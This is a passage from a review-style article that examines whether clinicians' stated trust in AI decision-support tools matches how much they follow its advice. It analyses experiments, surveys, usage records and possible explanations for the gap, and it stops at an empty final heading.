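Other research on clinicians mostly finds a link in the same direction. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. In two, clinicians with a more negative attitude toward AI agreed with its recommendations less often, and in one, attitude made no difference. Only five of the 45 measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

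### Lower trust and higher agreement in strep throat screening

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) report a clearer mismatch in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Their 121 participants were US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each participant reviewed eight patients with a sore throat, described by age, sex, symptoms and a smartphone photo of the throat, and decided whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection.

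For the first four patients, clinicians had the Centor score, an established checklist that estimates the probability of strep from signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the other four, they saw an AI's diagnosis with either figures for the AI's overall accuracy, a chart of the features behind its diagnosis, or photos of similar and contrasting cases. They rated their trust in the advice after each patient.

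| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature chart | AI with example cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Diagnoses agreeing with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Strep cases recognised | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep recognised | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

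Clinicians trusted the AI significantly less than the Centor score with two of the three displays, but they agreed with the AI far more often with all three. Gomez and colleagues infer that the AI's advice can influence clinicians who consciously don't trust it.

This inference depends on an unfair comparison between agreement with the AI and agreement with the Centor score. The AI gave a positive or negative result, while the Centor score gave a probability, which was 11 to 17% for the patients who had strep and 5 to 10% for those who didn't. Gomez and colleagues counted 11 to 17% as advice to diagnose strep. But a clinician who believed the score completely would have concluded that all four patients probably didn't have strep, and would have scored 50% for agreement and 0% for recognising strep. The clinicians' actual figures of 42% and 10% may therefore show that they believed the score.

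Agreement and accuracy are also the same in this experiment because the AI was always right. Each half had two infected and two uninfected imaginary patients, so the agreement rate is the average of the two recognition rates. For the display with accuracy figures, that is (62% + 77%) / 2 = 69.5%. Accuracy rose, but the experiment can't show what these clinicians would have done with wrong advice.

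The AI probably changed many diagnoses, given how few strep cases the clinicians recognised before they had it. But clinicians always worked without the AI first and then used it with different patients, and nobody recorded what they would have decided unaided for those later patients. An average trust rating of 4.6 out of 7 also does not suggest much distrust.

The test orders in the last row of the table match the clinicians' trust ratings, although their diagnoses alone seem to contradict them. When using the two displays they trusted less than the Centor score, clinicians ordered significantly more tests for patients without strep. They may adopt an AI's diagnosis as their best guess but still order a test because they don't trust the AI enough to act on its diagnosis alone.

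### A ranking of intentions

Some studies that report on "behavioral trust" include no decisions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared OpenAI's o3, an "agentic" model that can search guidelines and use calculators or image tools while it works on a case, with two models that can't: o3 with its tools switched off and the older GPT-4o.

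Three physicians judged the models' answers to 315 cases from exams, textbooks and similar sources, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84% of cases. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put the agentic model's first in 49% of cases, against 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues call this ranking behavioural trust and report that it correlated with trust in the reasoning at 0.61.

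The physicians treated no patients, real or invented, and never gave a diagnosis of their own that the AI could have changed. They also had to rank one answer first even when all three were bad, so ranking an answer first doesn't mean the physician would have used it. The correlation of 0.61, like the one in the breast cancer experiment, is between two opinions, so it is not evidence about reliance.

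The same problem affects the paper's figure for over-reliance. The agentic model was wrong in about 205 cases, and physicians ranked its answer first in 49 of them, or 23.9%. Random ranking would have put it first in a third of those cases, so the lower figure suggests some discernment. And when the other two answers were also wrong, physicians had to put a wrong answer first.

### Pharmacists who liked the tool and kept their own dose

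Vancomycin is difficult to dose because too little leaves the infection untreated and too much can damage the kidneys. At the Mayo Clinic, where pharmacists have broad authority to choose the dose, researchers built an AI tool that recommends how much to give and how often. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* reports their interviews with 13 Mayo pharmacists in March and April 2020.

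The pharmacists were generally favourable, and one called the tool "a great project". Eight of the 13 agreed that such a tool could affect their dosing decisions, and nine agreed that it could improve their ability to make those decisions and that they would use it.

Each pharmacist then chose a dosing plan for eight intensive care patients based on real cases, saw the tool's recommendation and said whether they would change their plan. Of the 104 plans, 88 differed from the tool's. The pharmacists kept their own plan in 69 of those 88 cases (78%) and changed it in the other 19.

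Pharmacists made the 19 changes mainly when their dose was already close to the tool's, so even these may have altered the treatment very little. Some said they would choose a dose between their own and the tool's. The tool had the least influence where it disagreed most with the pharmacist, which is where its advice could have done the most good or harm.

The pharmacists gave various reasons for refusing. Some were confident in their own dose. Others objected that the tool did not explain its recommendations, or that it relied on data from a single moment when a patient's kidney function could change within a day. One wanted to start with a high dose until the laboratory had identified the bacteria. Another would not change a dose "unless you told me that I had a 95% chance of overdosing". That threshold is very high for a drug that can injure the kidneys, and a tool with realistic uncertainty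 would rarely reach it.

This is the opposite of the gap that Gomez and colleagues describe, but it may be smaller than it looks. Nine of the 13 pharmacists were neutral on whether they would perform better with the tool, so their enthusiasm was limited. Several valued it as a prompt to double-check their own work. A pharmacist can sincerely welcome a second opinion, consider it, and still keep her own. The pharmacists may also have praised the tool partly out of politeness, because the team that built it was questioning colleagues at its own hospital and, by its own account, asked some leading questions.

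The pharmacists were not unusually stubborn either. They changed their plan in 22% of disagreements, compared with about 11% for the dermatologists and 5% for the veterinary radiologists who gave a first answer. This comparison makes the pharmacists look somewhat more willing to change their minds than they were, because the difference between two doses can be trivial, which is usually not true of two diagnoses.

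As with the sepsis doses, there was no agreed right answer, so we cannot tell how many of the 69 refusals were under-reliance. The pharmacists only said what they would do and had no order to sign, although stating a choice about a particular dose is closer to a decision than ranking three answers. The paper does not compare each pharmacist's opinion of the tool with their refusals, so the pharmacists who were keenest on the tool may have been the ones who changed their doses.

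### Measures and gaps compared

| Study | Participants | Trust measure | Reliance measure | Direction of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians (unverified) | Trust, transparency and likelihood of acting, rated for each recommendation | Accepting or rejecting each recommendation, with no first answer | Possible: lower trust in wrong advice, but half of it accepted; no test of individual pairs |
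| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Five statements about the system, after the task | Movement from a first answer (weight of advice, RAIR, RSR) | None: trust modestly predicts reliance, which was low |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 20 doctors per condition; also members of the public | Trust in the AI from 0 to 10, after each case | Switching to the AI's answer in the next case | None: trust predicts over-reliance and under-reliance |
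| Gomez and colleagues | 121 telehealth clinicians | Three statements about the advice, after each case | Agreement with advice, with no first answer; tests ordered | Less trust but more agreement, on an uneven comparison; test orders match trust |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 physicians | Preference for a model's reasoning | None: a ranking of willingness to adopt answers | Not testable |
| *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* | 13 hospital pharmacists | Interview questions about the tool in general | Stated willingness to change a first dose | Favourable opinion, but own dose kept in 69 of 88 disagreements |

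## Surveys, interviews and usage records from practice

In most of the experiments, clinicians used an unfamiliar tool on invented patients or patients whose treatment was long over. Clinicians who answer surveys and interviews may already use AI in their daily work, and some of these tools record what clinicians do.

### Trust in five surveys

In one recent survey, 82% of clinicians cited lack of trust in AI as a problem, while in another, 82% of physicians said they trusted AI's recommendations. Both numbers can be accurate because the surveys had different questions and respondents.

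The first figure is from *Survey* (2026), in which epocrates, the maker of a medical reference app, questioned 519 clinicians. The second is from Alhazmi's *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), an online survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia.

Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the clinical reference database UpToDate, sponsored another survey, in which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 355 US clinicians in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer reports the results on trust in *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*.

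In January and February 2026, 1,692 physicians answered at least some of the questions in the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run by the American Medical Association, a professional body for US doctors. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 specialists in digestive diseases across the Asia-Pacific region for *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*.

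| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| epocrates | Problems with AI | 82% cited lack of trust |
| Alhazmi | Trust in AI recommendations for clinical decisions | 49% trusted them strongly, 33% partly |
| Wolters Kluwer | Concerns about AI | 74% cited hallucinations (plausible statements that the software has made up) |
| AMA | Feelings about the growing use of AI in their work | 37% more excited than concerned, 40% equally both |
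| Schulz and colleagues | Belief in a colleague's account of an AI tool, and in algorithms' ability to outperform people | Average of 5.07 out of 7 |

A clinician who cites lack of trust as a problem may mean that she can't tell when to believe the software, or that her colleagues won't use it. Both are weaker claims than saying she distrusts AI. The epocrates article's headline says that clinicians "do not trust" AI, but the article doesn't give the wording of the question. It also reports that 52% of the clinicians who use AI think it improves their ability to support patients.

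Clinicians who used AI cited lack of trust more often (89%) than the sample as a whole. Since about 70% of the sample used AI, the figure for everyone else must have been around two-thirds:

(82 − 0.70 × 89) / 0.30 ≈ 66

Complaints about trust were more common among AI users than among non-users, probably partly because users had seen AI make mistakes. They mentioned hallucinations and errors in AI-written notes, among other things.

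Alhazmi's Saudi figure of 82% combines physicians who trusted AI strongly with those who trusted it only partly. The same answers could also be reported as half of physicians not fully trusting AI. In the same survey, 64% said that AI will always need human oversight in clinical decisions.

Alhazmi recruited through hospital posters and social media posts, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents may not have been physicians. Fifteen of the 201 were 25 or younger, gave a diploma as their level of education and reported three to five years' experience as a physician, which is hard to reconcile with the length of medical training.

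Schulz and colleagues measured trust by asking doctors to imagine a colleague telling them about an AI tool for finding, classifying or removing polyps in the bowel. The doctors then answered "Do you fully believe the colleague, or will you harbor doubts?" and said whether they believed an algorithm could sometimes do better than people. A doctor could score low on the first question because she doubts the colleague, or high on the second while still distrusting the tool in her own clinic.

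A press release from Wolters Kluwer Health describes "a significant trust gap", but the published results on trust mostly cover concerns and safeguards. Clinicians who worried about hallucinations did not necessarily distrust AI, since any sensible user of a language model should worry about them. In the same survey, 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up, and 77% said they verify AI output, largely by consulting databases such as UpToDate or following the links to its sources. The verification figure may well be accurate, but Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate and so has a commercial interest in it.

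The AMA's published results include no direct question about whether physicians trust AI's advice. They do show how much the share of physicians counted as concerned depends on the cut-off. The reported 88% who are concerned about AI causing a loss of skills includes those who are only "mildly" concerned. When physicians rated the risk to their own skills from 1 to 5, 28% chose 4 or 5, compared with 70% for the skills of students and residents.

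Counting partial trust as trust adds 33 percentage points to the Saudi figure. Sampling error is much smaller, at about 5 points in either direction for a random sample of 355 people.

### How many physicians use AI

In the AMA's surveys, the share of physicians who named at least one current use of AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, though the list of uses they chose from had also grown, to 17. The AMA's announcement of the 2026 results said that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, an answer that wasn't available in 2023.

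Physicians don't always know whether they are using AI, especially when it is built into other software. In its previous survey, in November 2024, the AMA (2025) found that 32% of physicians were certain they used clinical AI tools, 26% were certain they didn't, and about 41% were not certain either way.

Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed 3,151 of its members and found that 63% used AI in January 2026, TechTarget reported. The sample was not designed to represent all US physicians, according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November, more than half of physicians in a new Doximity survey said they used AI every day while still worrying about its accuracy.

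### Using AI while distrusting it

"Use" in these surveys covers very different activities. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document visits or billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The results on use and trust together therefore don't show that clinicians rely on advice they don't trust, although the headline of the epocrates article comes close to that claim.

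A doctor who lets software write her consultation notes but would never accept its diagnosis shows no gap between trust and behaviour, because she uses it only for the job she trusts it with. She may not fully trust it even with the notes. One paediatric specialist told epocrates that she reviews everything her note-writing tool produces.

Percentages for a whole group also don't show how many people use AI without trusting it. According to the Saudi survey's abstract, 52 of the 201 physicians had used AI in the previous year, and 165 trusted AI's recommendations, which leaves 36 who did not say they trusted them. All of those 36 might be among the 52 users, or none might be, so the share of users who did not report trust could be anything from 0% to 69%.

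The same numbers do show a mismatch in the other direction. At least 113 of the 165 physicians who trusted AI's recommendations hadn't used AI in the past year, since only 52 physicians had used it. Most of the 113 may have had no access to AI, as the barriers they reported included cost and lack of training. However, the figure for use, 25.9%, is doubtful, because the paper's introduction gives the same percentage as the result of an earlier study in Jeddah, and the results section doesn't mention it.

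Survey percentages are sometimes high enough to guarantee that some clinicians both report a lack of trust in AI and use it for clinical decisions. In the epocrates survey, 89% of AI users cited lack of trust, and about 44% of respondents or users used AI for clinical decision support. If the 44% refers to users, at least 33% of users (89 + 44 − 100) did both.

These clinicians consult AI about patients' care and complain about its trustworthiness. This is closer to the behaviour in question, but it doesn't show that they follow the advice. According to epocrates, clinicians use AI to check that a plan fits the guidelines, think of other possible diagnoses or confirm that they haven't missed anything obvious. Someone who distrusts a tool could consult it every day in this way and overrule it whenever it disagrees with her, so we would need records of her decisions to know whether she follows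 its advice.

### Trainees who say the decision stays theirs

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Baden-Württemberg, Germany (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, most commonly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They used it mainly for clinical questions, such as possible diagnoses in unclear cases, or drug doses and alternatives.

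Fourteen of the 17 said that the decision remained with the physician. One would "never simply adopt it or rely on it". Another said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Most had seen the software produce made-up information.

Four trainees thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more easily swayed by AI. Seven thought the same of general practitioners, who often have no colleague at hand to discuss a case with. Three acknowledged a risk to themselves. According to the paper's text, each of these three had had a case in which they were at risk of being strongly influenced, which could mean a near miss. But according to a table in the same paper, they admitted to being strongly influenced, which would be reliance.

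Dreher and colleagues also list which trainees expressed each view. The three who acknowledged that AI had strongly influenced a decision, or might have, were among seven who warned that plausible answers invite uncritical acceptance. Five of those seven also said that the decision stays with the physician, so at least one of the three must have said this too.

When a doctor says the decision is hers, she means that she has the authority to make it and takes responsibility for it. That can be true even if she prescribes something different because of what ChatGPT suggested. Fourteen trainees used AI as a source of ideas, and an idea that adds a disease to the list of possibilities or leads to another blood test has changed the patient's care. That is reliance by the definition used here, although the trainee may not think of it that way.

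The interviews can't show how often clinicians follow AI advice they distrust. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, and nobody recorded what the trainees asked the software or what they then did for the patient. Most of this use was on personal devices and free apps, so a practice would probably find no trace of it in its own records.

### What usage records add

Companies that run AI tools have usage records, which can be very large. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in October 2026, of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions. The records cover 270 million queries from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners between January 2024 and June 2026. The service's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

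The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose. About 52% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty. This matters for over-reliance because the German trainees said that spotting an error requires some prior knowledge of the subject.

These records suggest that surveys may understate how much AI contributes to clinical decisions. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence which blood thinner is safest for a patient with failing kidneys might report this in the AMA survey as "summaries of medical research and standards of care", which sounds like background reading. The records would count the same query as a treatment decision. Physicians in that survey other than the 17% who use AI for diagnosis could therefore also be following its advice.

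The usage records are good evidence that clinicians seek AI advice about treatment on a large scale, but they don't show that clinicians follow it against their own stated judgement. A doctor may have chosen the drug before she asked, or read the answer and ignored it. The records also don't show whether she trusts the service.

Other tools, such as software that alerts staff to possible sepsis, can log whether a doctor dismissed an alert and what she ordered next. Reading these logs at face value can overstate or understate the alerts' influence. A doctor who orders antibiotics after an alert may have been about to order them anyway, and one who clicks "dismiss" may then examine the patient because of the alert. To test whether alerts influence doctors, researchers could look for a sudden jump in antibiotic orders at the risk score that triggers an alert, much as Fogliato and colleagues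 did with the red triangles on dogs' X-rays.

AI tools that draft text are common but less relevant to the gap between stated trust and actual reliance. In the AMA survey, 19% of physicians used AI to draft replies to patients' messages. In an international survey by Philips, a maker of medical equipment, 52% of clinicians used it to transcribe notes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Clinicians report AI use expands patient capacity, boosts efficiency*.

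Logs from note-writing tools can record how long a doctor spends writing and how much of each draft she keeps. Doctors might say that such a tool saves them an hour a day, while the log shows that they spend as long on their notes as before. That mismatch would be about time rather than trust in clinical advice. The doctors might not be mistaken, either, because the tool could make the same hour less tiring.

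A drafted reply to a patient can also be clinical advice, even if the hospital bought the software to save typing. For example, a draft might tell a patient with chest pain to wait for the next appointment. If the doctor would have told the patient to come in at once but sends the draft unchanged, she has relied on the software for a serious clinical decision. A log that counts only how many drafts doctors send would count that reply the same as a reminder about opening hours.

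### Cardiologists and AI in a trial of heart scans

A study published in 2026 sets clinicians' views beside records from real patients for a diagnostic task. Cardiologists use stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart at rest and under strain, to look for disease of the coronary arteries. In a British trial called PROTEUS, researchers randomly assigned patients to have their scans read with or without a report from EchoGo Pro, an AI system that classes a patient's risk of severe disease as high or low. Mahdavi, White and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, compared the cardiologists' readings with the AI's for 854 patients in the group with AI reports:

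| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The published rates of agreement and disagreement between the cardiologist and the AI are 60% (512 of 854) and 13%. Most of the rest are the 222 scans (26%) that the AI rejected for poor image quality, which left no advice to follow or ignore. Among the 625 patients for whom both reached a conclusion, the cardiologist and the AI agreed on 82%.

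Even 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these patients had a negative result from both. The cardiologists found disease in 18.4% of the 625 and the AI in 11.8%. If the two sets of readings had been completely unrelated, they would still have agreed on

0.184 × 0.118 + 0.816 × 0.882 ≈ 0.74

or 74% of patients. When a cardiologist did find disease, the AI rated the patient as high risk in only 38 of 115 cases.

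None of this measures reliance, because the study doesn't compare the cardiologists' readings before and after they saw the AI's report. The cardiologists and the AI may have disagreed about the same 113 patients from the start, with no cardiologist changing their mind. Or they may have first disagreed about 150, and the cardiologists changed their minds about 37, a switch rate of about 25%. The table would look the same either way. Comparing how often cardiologists diagnosed disease in this group and in the trial's other group, which had no AI reports, could reveal an average effect of the AI, but Mahdavi and colleagues analyse only the group with reports.

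In some of the disagreements, the cardiologist and the AI may both have been right. A cardiologist's reading counted as positive if part of the heart wall moved abnormally under stress, whereas the AI's "high risk" meant an artery narrowed by at least 70%. Agreement was also less common for patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease. The software analyses only the images, but a cardiologist also knows the patient's history and may have had good reason to differ.

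Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed a separate group of 61 UK consultant cardiologists, recruited through a paid survey panel. They asked how confident the cardiologists would need to be in their own diagnosis to disregard AI advice that contradicted it. The average answer was 69% if the cardiologist had found disease and the AI had not, and 65% if the AI had found disease and the cardiologist had not.

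Cardiologists with more confidence in AI set a higher threshold for overruling it. In the first scenario, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with a threshold 7.7 percentage points higher (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 14). In the second, the estimate was 4.6 points and not statistically significant. The paper's abstract calls the positive association paradoxical, but it is expected if trust affects reliance. In both scenarios, cardiologists were predicting their own behaviour, so the result links stated trust to stated intention.

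Most respondents said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering more tests, reviewing the patient's data or asking a colleague. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to seek confirmation "rather than automation bias". The answers don't rule out automation bias, because someone prone to it could sincerely give the same ones.

The survey was about AI tools generally rather than EchoGo Pro, and the study doesn't link respondents' opinions to readings from the trial, so it can't show whether the most sceptical cardiologists were the ones who disagreed with the AI. Few studies of diagnosis or treatment seem able to show this, even among those Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

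Data from the trial could show whether cardiologists investigate further when they disagree with the AI, as those surveyed said they do. In 36 patients, the cardiologist found no disease but the AI reported a high risk. If they do, those 36 should have had more follow-up tests than similar patients whom both the cardiologist and the AI classed as healthy.

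## Why statements and decisions can diverge

A doctor who rates an AI tool 2 out of 5 and then moves the dose she prescribes towards its suggestion may not have noticed its influence. She may also have been too busy to check the suggestion, feared that a patient would sue if she ignored it, or correctly judged that this particular suggestion was good. The apparent gap may also be mostly noise, because a few imprecise ratings and decisions can hide a strong link between trust and reliance.

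### Anchoring on the suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number or answer they have just seen. If an AI recommends 200 millilitres, a doctor who adjusts downwards until the dose seems reasonable might stop at 160, even if she would have chosen 100 on her own. Her opinion of the AI doesn't affect this process, so if anchoring is the cause, advice should shift sceptics' and enthusiasts' estimates about equally. It should have less influence on clinicians who have already settled on an answer, and even a number they know is irrelevant should shift their estimates towards it.

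Gaube and colleagues suspected anchoring when the AI label made no significant difference to physicians' diagnoses. The results from veterinary radiologists also fit anchoring, because those who committed to a diagnosis first followed slightly fewer of the AI's flags. But on the simulated intensive care ward, physicians chose their doses before seeing the AI's and still changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. The dermatologists who trusted their system more also followed it more, which anchoring alone doesn't predict. None of these experiments ran the cleanest test, which would be to show clinicians a number they know is irrelevant.

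### The effort of checking

Accepting advice can take one click, but rejecting it responsibly means finding out what is wrong with it. A doctor who distrusts AI but has two minutes per patient may follow its advice anyway. If this explains the gap, clinicians would follow advice more often when they are busy, and their distrust would affect decisions mainly when the advice is easy to check.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation. They followed the automation's prompts more when their workload was higher. Neither their trust in automation generally nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically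 significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link with trust.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could open the underlying evidence with a click. Those who trusted the AI less tended to act on their distrust by relying more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, the evidence was behind links to outside pages, and people opened at least one only 22 to 28% of the time.

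Physicians can follow an AI's advice even when the evidence on the screen contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians recruited online decided which of 60 imaginary patients should get a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

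Following the labels also produced misleading evidence that supported them. At those rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Physicians could look up the evidence freely, but interpreting it took real effort, because they had to compare recoveries with and without the drug within each group from memory.

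### What clinicians notice and admit

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements and, when asked, give a reason that sounds plausible. In one of their examples, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. A doctor might similarly say she chose a dose because of the patient's blood pressure when the AI's suggested dose also influenced her.

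This can explain why a doctor would wrongly deny that AI influenced her, but it explains low trust ratings less well. She may know that she dislikes a tool and be wrong only about whether it influenced her. To test this, researchers could ask clinicians how much the advice changed each decision and compare their answers with the actual change. The clinical experiments mostly asked about trust or usefulness instead.

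Vinas and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that people also have implicit attitudes, which operate automatically and may differ from the attitudes they report. This could be why their physicians' reported attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how strongly they followed its labels. The experiment did not measure implicit attitudes, and without that measurement the explanation can fit almost any result. The physicians also rated the labels 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average, so most of them were not following advice they distrusted.

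People also tend to think that persuasion works better on others than on themselves. The best medical evidence comes from research on drug promotion. *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a systematic review, found that 38 to 69% of students, depending on the survey, thought promotion influenced their fellow students, while 24 to 63% thought it influenced them personally. In *Turkish Final Year Medical Students’ Exposure to and Attitudes Concerning Drug Company*, about 70% agreed that contact with drug companies influences physicians' prescribing, and 50% agreed that their own contact might influence their prescribing. Some students may be right that they are less susceptible than the average student, but this can't be true of all of them.

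Doctors may think the same way about AI. More of the German trainees saw a risk for general practitioners than for themselves, although some may have counted themselves among the general practitioners, since they were training in general practice. But the ten physicians whom Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried that both they and their colleagues might default to the AI's decision in a fast-paced hospital.

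Clinicians may also give the answers they think a good professional should give. Doctors see independent judgement as part of their job, so a doctor may understate how much she relies on software. She could also overstate it out of politeness when talking to the people who built the tool, as the Mayo pharmacists may have done. If professional image is the cause, clinicians' answers should change with the audience while their decisions stay the same. Gaube and colleagues raised this possibility for the radiologists in their 2021 experiment, but those radiologists took part online, for researchers they were unlikely to meet, so they had little reason to impress anyone.

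### Good reasons to follow a tool one distrusts

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people, not only clinicians, accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. Accepting such advice can be sensible, whether it concerns a diagnosis or a dose.

Suppose that a patient has one of two diseases, and that the doctor thinks it is the first with probability p. A tool that is right with probability a, and whose errors are independent of hers, suggests the second. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the tool is right are

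(1 − p)/p × a/(1 − a)

When a doctor and an AI tool disagree, the tool is more likely to be right if its usual accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own answer. In that case she should switch, assuming that wrongly switching and wrongly keeping her answer are equally bad. A doctor who thinks a tool is right 65% of the time might reasonably rate her trust in it at 2 out of 5. She should still take its answer when she is only 55% sure of her own, and overrule it when she is 80% sure.

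By this rule, the UK cardiologists' threshold for overruling AI (65 to 69% confidence in their own diagnosis) is sensible for someone who thinks the tool is right about two-thirds of the time.

If clinicians reason like this, they should follow advice mainly when they are unsure or when the advice looks sound, and their general opinion of the tool should matter less. The CORA experiment fits this prediction, because physicians accepted far more of the corrections they needed when they thought a cited passage supported the answer. The study by Küper and colleagues fits it poorly. Dermatologists who switched mainly when they had good reason to doubt themselves should have given up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but those in the study gave up right answers at least as readily.

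The physicians had some reason to follow the AI's meaningless labels at first, because nothing else distinguished one patient from another. That reason had weakened by the sixtieth patient. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, Vinas and colleagues used a drug that had no effect. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0.

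### Fear of liability

A doctor may follow advice she doesn't believe because she fears that ignoring it would look worse in court. Experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear has some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite US evidence that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI recommendations. However, Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

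Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, were wary of the legal position when their own assessment conflicted with the AI's. But legal fears can also push doctors away from AI. Mansi and Riedl point out that a physician who expects to be blamed whatever the software recommends may disregard it altogether. They also cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, so changing the law might not change their behaviour much.

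If liability makes doctors follow AI, they should follow it more when there is a record of any disagreement. In the pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists were told in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists' false alarm rate was 86.0% if the results would be kept and 80.5% if they would not (p = 0.03). When it wrongly reported nothing abnormal, they missed 33.0% of abnormalities if the results would be kept and 26.7% if they would not, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Two of the researchers suggest that radiologists agreed with the AI more out of fear, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023).

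The analysis included only five radiologists, none of whom faced a real lawsuit. The radiologists missed about ten times as many abnormalities with wrong advice as without AI, even when they expected that the AI's results would not be saved. Fear of saved results may have made wrong advice more influential, but most of its influence had another cause.

### General attitudes and particular decisions

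Ajzen and Fishbein, whose scheme Lee and See borrowed, argued in 1977 that an attitude predicts behaviour well only if both concern the same action towards the same thing in the same circumstances. A doctor's opinion of "AI in medicine" covers hundreds of tools, while her vasopressor decision concerns one number for one patient. General attitudes should therefore predict decisions poorly, and judgements of specific advice should predict them better.

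Much of the clinical evidence fits the idea that judgements about specific advice predict clinicians' responses to it better than general attitudes do. General attitudes barely predicted doses in the 2023 sepsis experiment, and barely predicted trust in individual recommendations in the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. Physicians' judgements of CORA's citations concerned the advice in front of them, and these corresponded closely to their decisions.

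The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* are an exception to Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, which predicts that their rating of the labels' reliability would correlate more strongly with the labels' effect on their prescribing than their general attitude to AI would. The published test statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.02 for the reliability rating, compared with about 0.18, ignoring direction, for a positive attitude to AI in general (p = 0.073). The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

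Ratings of particular advice may also match decisions more closely than ratings of AI in general, because clinicians usually give them at about the time of the decision and may want the two to be consistent.

### How noise hides a link

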